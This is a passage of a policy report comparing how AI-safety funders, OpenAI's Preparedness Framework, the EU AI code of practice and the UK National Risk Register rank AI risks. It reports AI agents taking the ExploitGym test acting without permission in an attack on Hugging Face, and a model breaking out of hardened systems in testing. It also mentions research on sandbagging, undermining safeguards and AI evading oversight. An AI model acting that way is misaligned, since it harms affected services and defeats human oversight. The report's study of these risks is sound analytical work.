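On these figures Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026. Its spending will more than double, but its share is falling, mainly because Longview, which advises wealthy donors, is growing and the OpenAI Foundation has begun funding this work. The percentages are rough because some money appears twice, for example when Coefficient Giving supports an organisation that makes grants itself. The Longview estimate also doubles its total for the first half of the year, and may include other causes. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* mentions a $10 million nuclear consortium that Longview helped to launch.

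Other funders have different priorities. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, focuses on misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems and the welfare of AI systems, which the Delphi study's scale of harm left out. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits, off-switches and liability laws for AI.

For many recipients, the market share matters less than whether anyone could replace their main donor. A group that depends on Coefficient Giving may have to close if one programme officer changes their mind, and it may start choosing projects it expects the officer to like. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient Giving has acknowledged its "concentrated share" of AI safety funding and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

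### AI wealth and the people who check AI companies

A much larger sum may come from AI companies' employees and owners. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer estimated that those promises were worth about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. If the founders gave away a tenth of that each year, with half of each year's giving going to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.9 billion annually, more than all the funders in the digest expect to give in 2026.

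Those fractions are only an illustration. The founders may give slowly, and Transformer expects some of the money from Anthropic's staff to go to election campaigns and global health. Smith cites an estimate that planned share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger calculated that spending a tenth of that each year would mean about $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. A fall in the companies' value would shrink all these figures.

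The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs its work on "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. This work therefore addresses a present harm alongside catastrophic ones. Because the foundation's wealth rises with OpenAI's value, a grant that led to costly limits on the company could reduce what the foundation can give.

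Critics worry that these donors will pay the people who are supposed to check their companies. Even if nobody suppressed a finding, donors who believe in Anthropic's approach would naturally support groups that test its models or help it write better safety policies, and would be less likely to support PauseAI, which wants AI development to stop. Holly Elmore, who heads PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests. Her accusation does not establish that motive, since grantmakers can also reject a group because they doubt its strategy.

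Karnofsky, who made AI a priority at Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. He led work on the February 2026 version of its safety policy, which calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. He has also written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the kinds of non-profits that might do those reviews. A reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

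Recipients differ in their policies on money from AI companies and their staff. The AI testing organisation METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, has no published policy on donations from these companies' staff.

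Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires investigators to list close relationships and financial interests that overlap with their grants. The funder's lawyers can then bring in an independent reviewer or remove the investigator from the case. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The policy covers employees' interests but not donors' interests, which are the critics' main concern.

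Berger rejects the suggestion that his organisation is becoming an arm of one company. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", he told Smith. He also argues that outside money is necessary because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. His best example is Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that Coefficient Giving helped to start and that OpenAI called in to analyse the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Without donors, such a group might not have existed. But the example does not fully answer the critics, because Redwood's main donor was not a shareholder in OpenAI, the company that called it in.

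One critic of the arrangement has proposed a test for capture. If capture is occurring, money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of AI safety funding within five years, and organisations that call for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest of the field. Slower growth alone would be weak evidence of capture, because those organisations might also have weaker proposals.

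### Whether several large funders would be better than one

An adviser to wealthy donors has argued that two organisations the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as large, because recipients would have somewhere else to apply, one group's mistakes would matter less, and a scandal or bankruptcy would do less damage. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 ended grants that many charities had relied on. The adviser also runs a small fund, and so would benefit if donors followed this advice.

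The strongest argument against splitting is the "unilateralist's curse". When any funder can act alone, a harmful project gets money even if only the most optimistic funder supports it. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project and a 60% chance of recognising a good one. Going from one funder to three independent funders raises the chance that a harmful project gets money from 5% to about 14%, and the chance that a good project does from 60% to about 94%. That trade-off is worthwhile if the worst possible grant only wastes money, but it could be terrible if a grant might speed up a dangerous technology. The S-process has the same risk, since one enthusiastic recommender is enough, but its funders can still veto a grant.

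The figures assume that funders judge independently. New foundations that hired from Coefficient Giving and consulted the same advisers would share many of its blind spots. Splitting funding among them would then bring fewer benefits, though a recipient could still survive the loss of one donor.

Coefficient Giving has chosen to bring in other donors. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, and it offers pooled funds and research so that donors don't need to build their own foundations. This makes the money less dependent on one fortune, but if these donors follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations, its staff will have more influence over the ranking of risks.

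### Foundations that start from present harms

Other American foundations focus on different problems. In October 2025, ten of them, including the Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla foundations, launched the Humanity AI coalition and pledged $500 million over five years. Its priorities are democracy, education, work, culture and security. Several of its members had also joined the $200 million pledge of November 2023. The coalition does not rank its priorities by the likelihood of catastrophe, and extinction is not among them.

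The money comes to $100 million a year if spread evenly, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026. This gives some support to Müller and Spielkamp's complaint that extinction research receives outsized resources. But the comparison is incomplete because the member foundations also make their own grants, governments enforce laws against fraud and discrimination, and some of Coefficient Giving's AI grants pay for work that could also reduce present harms.

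Coefficient Giving and Humanity AI could agree about the size of the danger to democracy and still disagree about where the next grant should go. When Smith asked why Coefficient Giving did not invest more in American democracy, Berger replied that it did spend money there but that the cause was less neglected than others. Humanity AI treats democracy as a priority because AI could damage it, regardless of how many other donors already support it.

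## OpenAI's and the European Union's lists of risks to test for

Companies that build AI decide which risks to test a new model for before releasing it, and several publish their lists. A listed risk usually has its own tests, a threshold, and rules for what the company must do when a model reaches it. An unlisted risk may still get attention elsewhere in the company, but nobody has a reason under those rules to delay a release because of it.

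### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI published its first list in December 2023, in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. It had four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy and improve itself. The company rewrote the policy in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it:

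- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from advanced AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could produce the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
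- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

The three categories that met OpenAI's criteria are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI studies five others, which it calls research categories, but does not yet track them in the same way: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

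A risk must meet all five criteria to join OpenAI's tracked list, so even an extremely severe risk is left off if there are no good tests for it. In the worked example near the start, risk A had the larger expected harm over 30 years, but if nobody knew how to test for it, only risk B could be listed. Müller and Spielkamp complained that analysts favour dangers that are easy to model, and the second criterion makes that preference a rule. The rule makes sense for a testing programme, because a threshold that nobody can measure can't trigger anything, but it makes the list a poor guide to which risks are largest.

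OpenAI gave two main reasons for moving nuclear weapons to the research group. The first was that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, which makes the harm less likely. The second was that much of the necessary knowledge is secret, so the company cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. That secrecy limits what OpenAI can find out but has no bearing on how dangerous the weapons are.

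Similarly, OpenAI moved self-replication because it considered its own account of the threat too immature. Yet its definition of self-replication covers almost the same abilities as one of the most informative questions from the forecasters' adversarial collaboration.

Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert design a novel pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. High models require safeguards before release, and Critical models require them during development too. Neither threshold separates a disaster that kills thousands from one that kills everyone.

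### Who decides inside OpenAI

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders approves the accounts of each threat, reviews test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside experts may give opinions but have no vote.

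The policy also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, announce the change, and judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the competitor's. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity score from the expert panel, so the panel would probably have seen this clause as a weak point.

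### Why persuasion came off the list

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria but did not say which ones. Persuasion would probably meet the first, since a government could use AI to flood an election with falsehoods tailored to each voter. Researchers can also measure how much a conversation with a model changes someone's opinion, although predicting the effect on a whole country is much harder.

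The other three criteria are harder to meet. OpenAI measures severe harm in deaths, injuries and dollars, and a stolen election may involve none of these directly. Propagandists were already running influence campaigns in 2021, so a new danger would have to come from greater scale or lower cost. The damage also tends to build slowly, and a later election can sometimes undo it.

Which risks qualify depends on the units used to measure harm. A permanent worldwide dictatorship belongs in the top category on both the expert panel's scale and Bostrom's definition, even if nobody dies. Under OpenAI's definition, a dictatorship established without bloodshed would qualify only if it cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

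OpenAI explained that many problems of AI persuasion need solutions across whole systems or societies. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead rely on rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also supported technical standards and state bills for labelling AI-made content.

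The blogger thezvi criticised the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complaining that "key risk areas are being downgraded and excluded". The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told *Fortune* that it was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. The change removed a chance to spot a highly manipulative model before release, because an investigation can find an influence operation only after somebody has started one. OpenAI does have a reasonable point that a laboratory test of persuasiveness cannot show whether a campaign would succeed, since success also depends on money, audience and the rules of social media platforms.

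Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, alongside CBRN weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research, and was also exploring how to handle models that might undermine human control. In 2025, Anthropic had formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. It kept cyberattack under review and set no threshold for persuasion because it thought the risk was too poorly understood. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattack, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. These three companies and OpenAI all watch for help with weapons and cyberattacks. They differ mainly on manipulation and control, where good tests are scarcer.

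### What happened when a model reached the Critical level

One early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The 2025 policy called for halting further development at that level until the company had worked out adequate safeguards.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. This was the first such case. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

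By 1 September OpenAI was sure. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which Astra used previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened web browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. It refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, with access for advanced cybersecurity work limited at first to a small group of testers.

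The list clearly affected what OpenAI did, but only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. The company stopped only some of its work, continued the rest under tighter controls, and then judged its own safeguards sufficient.

The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a different weakness. The AI agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of cyberattack skills. OpenAI was measuring a risk on its tracked list when its models caused harm by acting without permission. The 2025 policy mostly left that danger to the research categories. According to the 2025 critique, cybersecurity was the only tracked category that triggered safeguards against a misaligned model.

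A single incident raised the priority of unauthorised action at OpenAI faster than the five criteria had, and the company responded with changes that went well beyond the list. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and new monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the new training practices as still in progress.

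### How the European Union drew up its list

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models carry "systemic risk". A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Under the Act, a systemic risk must meet three conditions:

- It comes specifically from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models.
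- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread widely through the products that other companies build on those models.

This definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and it lists fundamental rights alongside safety. It covers discrimination and election interference as well as bioweapons, if these risks arise from powerful models and spread widely.

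The Act left the practical details to a code of practice. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they are meeting their legal duties. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. ActuIA's *AI Act* reports 13 experts and more than 1,000 participants, including AI companies, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, chaired one of the three working groups on systemic risk.

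The EU's list became shorter during drafting. The first draft, in November 2024, named six risks: cyberattack, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. According to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, the second draft required companies to consider privacy, surveillance and other risks to fundamental rights only when they looked for "additional" risks. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy based mainly on the third draft of March 2025, does not include discrimination among its four known risks: cyberattack, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

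### The dispute over fundamental rights

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, complained that the drafters had ranked speculative risks above documented harm to people's rights. In March 2025, legislators who had negotiated the AI Act also protested to the Commission that companies no longer had to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, although the Act's definition of systemic risk included them.

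The biased US health algorithm and the Dutch tax authority's risk profiles both caused documented harm, but neither involved a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the code that deals with systemic risk, applies to the companies that provide such models, not to the AI systems that hospitals or tax offices use. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems like these, so the drafters could reasonably expect those rules to deal with much of the discrimination.

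Delays have since weakened that defence. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission can already enforce the duties on systemic risk, so the AI Act's protection against dangerous models comes more than a year before its protection against biased systems. Until then, older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

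The legislators also objected to who had made the change. Elected politicians had agreed on a broad definition, and appointed experts then narrowed what companies must do about the risks it covered. Someone who considers loss of control far more dangerous than discrimination could still object to that process.

The final code, published in July 2025, met the critics part of the way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess four specified risks:

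- CBRN weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattack
- harmful manipulation

They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) sets out the steps. A company compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, then identifies which are systemic risks of its model. For each systemic risk, it writes scenarios showing how the harm could happen.

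The search for risks is therefore compulsory again, but the company judges the results itself. It must include cyberattack but can leave out discrimination if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, although regulators may question that conclusion.

### Whether the code put manipulation back on OpenAI's list

OpenAI contributed to the code and announced in July 2025, in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, that it intended to sign it. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets the code and a Californian law on advanced AI. The new policy covers the code's four specified risks, including manipulation, which OpenAI had stopped tracking 13 months earlier.

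The code almost certainly caused this addition. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the safety policy that the code requires, and the framework's four categories match the code's. California's law cannot explain the addition, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes by unsupervised AI and models that evade control, but not manipulation. Nor had OpenAI changed its mind independently, since it still treats the Preparedness Framework, which leaves out persuasion, as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Microsoft made a similar change. Its 2025 list covered only CBRN weapons, cyberattack and advanced autonomy, and its 2026 list added loss of control and manipulation.

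OpenAI's three lists compare as follows:

| Risk | 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026, for legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Tracked | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Three tiers, mainly for biological and chemical threats |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked; most of the rest under research | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
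| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Dropped | Listed, without numbered tiers |

The last row shows how limited the change was. For weapons and cyberattack, the upper two tiers largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds of 2025, but for manipulation OpenAI had no earlier thresholds to adapt. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has not begun to estimate the probability and severity of harm, as it does for the other three risks. It still argues, much as it did in 2025, that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand.

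That position is hard to reconcile with the code. Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, an unofficial guide, lists five kinds of analysis for every systemic risk a company identifies: gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how the harm could happen, estimating the risk, and monitoring the model after release. For manipulation, OpenAI puts most of its emphasis on monitoring after release. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules, will have to judge whether that is enough.

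The duty to look for other risks has had less visible effect. OpenAI's public list contains only the four specified risks. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk may help to explain this, because it refers to severe harm and gives the example of an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Those figures, which come from the Californian law, are far lower than OpenAI's own threshold of thousands of deaths, but they still measure harm in lives and money. A model that discriminated against millions of job applicants would probably not meet them, although the EU's definition explicitly includes fundamental rights.

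### What companies must do about a listed risk

The code's safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. Before putting a model on the EU market, a company has to decide whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable and explain its decision in a report to the AI Office. It must add safeguards if the risks are not acceptable, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. It also has to publish summaries of its policy and reports where necessary.

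Another commitment is to assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and assuring that the system works. For EU purposes, OpenAI has given the oversight role to the board of its Irish subsidiary. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive still decides whether to release a model.

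The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can examine models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Companies that have not signed the code are subject to the same law and must show that they comply in some other way.

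The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked companies whose models carry systemic risk extra questions about their duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could provide evidence about risks a company left off its list.

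The EU's AI Office has little capacity to check those lists. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post and urged the office to use its powers more actively. A unit that small would find it easier to check whether a company has assessed the four specified risks than to prove that the company should have added a fifth.

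## The British National Risk Register

OpenAI and the EU compared AI risks only with other AI risks, but the British government also has to weigh them against floods, power cuts and terrorism. Its main public comparison is the National Risk Register, an open version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, covers 95 risks.

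### How officials score a risk

Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which estimates how likely the risk is and how much damage it would do. The owner starts with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) defines as the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely versions. In the current pandemic scenario, for example, half the population falls ill. Specialists from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the scenario and the estimates.

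The likelihood score is the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in a set period, which is two years for malicious acts and five years for accidents and natural hazards. For an attack, officials weigh the attackers' intentions and capability against the vulnerability of the target. For impact, they score seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services, the economy and the environment, and combine the results. The scales for likelihood, deaths and cost are:

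| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The two scores determine the risk's position on a five-by-five grid. A pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. For the most sensitive risks, such as attacks on infrastructure, officials publish only the average position of a group of risks.

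The two time periods make the grid less exact than it looks. A 10% chance works out to about 5% a year over two years, but only about 2% a year over five. A cyberattack could therefore be about two and a half times as likely in a given year as a flood with the same likelihood score.

Scores can also change a great deal when the danger itself has not. The impact score for a failure of water infrastructure rose from 1, the lowest, in 2025 to the highest in 2026. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that further analysis pointed to much more serious effects on essential services. Water companies have records of past failures, whereas a score for an AI catastrophe would rest on much less evidence and could change just as much.

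### Where AI appears

The grid includes only "acute" risks, which are distinct events that require an emergency response. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) classed AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. Climate change and antibiotic resistance are in the same class.

The UK government assesses chronic risks separately, in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates government policy, and the Government Office for Science studied 26 of these risks. They decided that probability scores work poorly for long-lasting, interconnected risks. They relied on published research, workshops about possible futures, and maps of how one risk makes another worse. The analysis describes the risks individually but does not rank them.

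The chapter on AI covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, cyberattacks, lost jobs and an arms race between countries. It also says that advanced AI might help someone design a biological weapon. It does not mention loss of control, but it warns that AI could advance faster than safety measures.

The 2026 register added seven risks and dropped one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, according to Defence Online (2026). The additions include interference in democracy, a large digital outage, and cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and police systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that each of the three cyberattacks scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact. The new edition mentions AI mainly as something that makes such attacks faster and easier to launch.

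The register has no entry for loss of control over AI, and so no score for it. None of the risks in the 2025 edition or added in 2026 is a failure of AI. AI cannot have its own score, but departments must now show how it and other chronic risks affect the acute risks they are responsible for. AI can therefore raise the score of a cyberattack or a biological attack.

The chronic label suits job losses and disinformation, which build up over years, better than it suits loss of control. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, was a distinct event that people had to respond to at once. Officials could write a similar worst-case scenario in which escaped AI agents disable a cloud provider that hospitals and banks depend on. The new entry for digital outages is a precedent, since it draws on the failure of CrowdStrike's security software in July 2024, though it took two years to appear.

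### How an extinction scenario would score

A scenario in which AI kills everyone might never be scored, because a reasonable worst case leaves out highly unlikely versions of an event. An official who thought extinction very improbable would instead write a milder scenario for scoring, perhaps one with a few thousand deaths.

If the extinction scenario were included in the register, it would score 5 for impact, the same as other disasters in the top band, which starts at just over 1,000 deaths. The bands for deaths rise about fivefold at each step. If the scale continued past 5 at that rate, a pandemic that killed 200,000 people in Britain would score 8, and the death of all of Britain's roughly 69 million people would score 11.

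Deaths abroad add little to a risk's impact score because officials mainly count harm to Britain. In the 2025 register, a hypothetical nuclear exchange that started by miscalculation and did not involve Britain or its allies scored 4 for impact, one point below a failure of the national electricity network.

The likelihood score depends on whose estimate officials use. The estimates discussed earlier cover much longer periods than five years, but spreading each one evenly over its own period gives a rough conversion:

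| Source of estimate | Original estimate | Chance over five years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.02% | 1 |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% by 2100 | Just under 0.2% | 1 |
| Toby Ord (existential catastrophe) | 10% in 100 years | 0.5% | 2 |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% in ten years | Over 5% | 4 or more |

On Hubinger's figure, extinction from AI would be at least as likely as a pandemic, while the tournament's figures would put it in the lowest column for likelihood. Spreading the probability evenly over the years probably overstates the early risk if the danger grows as AI improves. In the earlier example, risk A, at 0.01% over five years, would score 1 for likelihood, and risk B, at 5%, would score 3 or 4. If B killed more than 1,000 people in Britain, both would score 5 for impact, so B would rank first even though A has the larger expected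 harm over 30 years.

The grid can also place one risk above another that has far more expected deaths. A 0.1% chance of losing all 69 million people in Britain is an expected loss of 69,000 lives, while a 10% chance of an accident that kills 2,000 people is an expected loss of 200. The accident would have the same impact score and a likelihood score three points higher, even though its expected death toll is about 345 times smaller.

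The design is easy to defend because the register exists to help people plan for emergencies. For that purpose, it hardly matters that the top band has no upper limit. Hospitals, councils and fire services need to know how many casualties to prepare for, and none of them could respond to extinction. Officials also choose a representative set of risks rather than listing every danger, and they prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power.

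The grid does not show when one disaster is thousands of times larger than another, and this matters more when someone uses it to decide which catastrophe to prevent. The 2026 guide nevertheless says that standard scales allow organisations to compare threats accurately and prioritise their actions.

A high score does not guarantee good preparation either. Pandemics had long ranked among the most serious risks, but until 2023 the planning scenario was an illness like influenza. Pat McFadden, the minister responsible for the 2025 edition, wrote that the Covid-19 and Grenfell Tower disasters had shown the country was less prepared than it should have been.

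### A second register, for AI alone

In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis made no commitment in his reply, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He pointed instead to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which covered national security, defence, the economy and society, and included loss-of-control scenarios.

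The Central AI Risk Function, a team in the department, set up this register in 2023. It records the likelihood and impact of each risk, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so officials have presumably scored loss of control even though it is missing from the public grid. The team also tries to find a part of government to take responsibility for each risk, much as officials do for the national register.

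Ministers have disclosed little else. In February 2024 the Conservative government promised to publish the register and to call for evidence on it from that spring. When a member of Parliament asked how many risks it contained, the government did not give a number. That December, under a Labour government, the science minister Lord Vallance said only that ministers were considering how best to involve the public. None of these answers includes an entry or a score from the register, so outsiders can't tell whether officials think loss of control is more or less likely than a pandemic, or what harm they think it would cause.

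Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed scenario might help an attacker. But the government already deals with that problem in the national register by publishing average scores for groups of sensitive risks, including chemical and biological attacks, and it could do the same for AI.

There may also be no agreed definition of loss of control, in which case two departments could score quite different events under the same name. The government had commissioned RAND to study how to prepare for loss-of-control emergencies. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, RAND recommended in July 2025 that governments, developers and others agree on a clear definition and on criteria for detecting such an event. Seven months later, a member of Parliament asked how the science department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior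 minister there, described the government's research but gave no definition.

Andy Burnham's new government abolished the science department in July 2026, as Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026) reports. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, according to the UK Government's *machinery of government changes fact sheet*. It also answers questions in Parliament about the national register, so bringing the two sets of scores together should now be easier.

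### Criticism from the House of Lords

Criticism of how the UK assesses national risks predates the current concern about AI. In 2021 a House of Lords committee published a report on extreme risks that criticised "a culture of secrecy" in central government. The report also examined reasonable worst-case scenarios and the government's approach to long-term risks. In a later debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a member of the committee said there were cultural and institutional flaws in how the government assessed and prevented risks. The member added that people had admired the British system before Covid-19.

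Researchers on existential risk wanted the government to look further ahead. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at the University of Cambridge, urged it to do more to identify catastrophic and existential risks. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord recommended new units inside departments, each responsible for one kind of extreme risk. A defence and cybersecurity unit, for example, would keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The proposal fits a system in which departments own risks, because if no department owns a risk, nobody writes its scenario or argues for its score.

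The government has since become more open. Officials now revise the classified assessment whenever evidence changes, and ministers have brought in outsiders to challenge it. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* was also classified until the government published it in 2025. It is less clear that the treatment of chronic risks has improved. The register last included them in 2020, and they now have a fuller analysis of their own but no scores comparable with those for floods or terrorism. The two- and five-year periods are still too short for most estimates of extinction risk, and the top impact band still has no upper limit.

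### What the AI Security Institute studies

Loss of control gets more attention in British research than in the register. The government launched the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute to reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications" (quoted by the House of Lords Library). This focus, which determines much of what the institute studies, covers weapons, cyberattacks and systems that evade human control. A biased hiring algorithm would not normally qualify, even if it harmed many people.

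A risk can meet this test without being assigned a probability. The institute studies whether models are becoming able to evade human control and whether they tend to act against instructions. One team designs safeguards, such as having an AI monitor flag suspicious behaviour for people to check. Another funds research on preventing misalignment. Its Alignment Project, which has several funders, will distribute up to £27 million.

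Biological risks, which score near the top of the register, attract far more funding. The government has announced about £1 billion for health protection under a new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, together about a hundred times the Alignment Project's budget. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out the institute's other work on AI, and because laboratories cost more than research grants. Pandemics, unlike loss of control, have also already killed many people in Britain.

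In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that autonomous AI systems might in future escape human oversight. He thought it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm, though he was not predicting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

Narayan, by then the minister for AI, gave a personal ranking of AI risks in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction, in an interview reported in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026). Narayan took the warning seriously but was much more focused on cyberattacks, followed by biological and chemical dangers, and then models that go beyond what people have asked them to do. Narayan thought it took several large logical leaps to get from that last problem to an existential one, which is close to the sceptics' objection in the forecasters' adversarial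 collaboration. The ranking also resembles the National Risk Register, which has several entries for cyberattacks, a few for biological and chemical attacks, and none for models that exceed their instructions.

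## The US assessment of global catastrophic risk ordered by Congress

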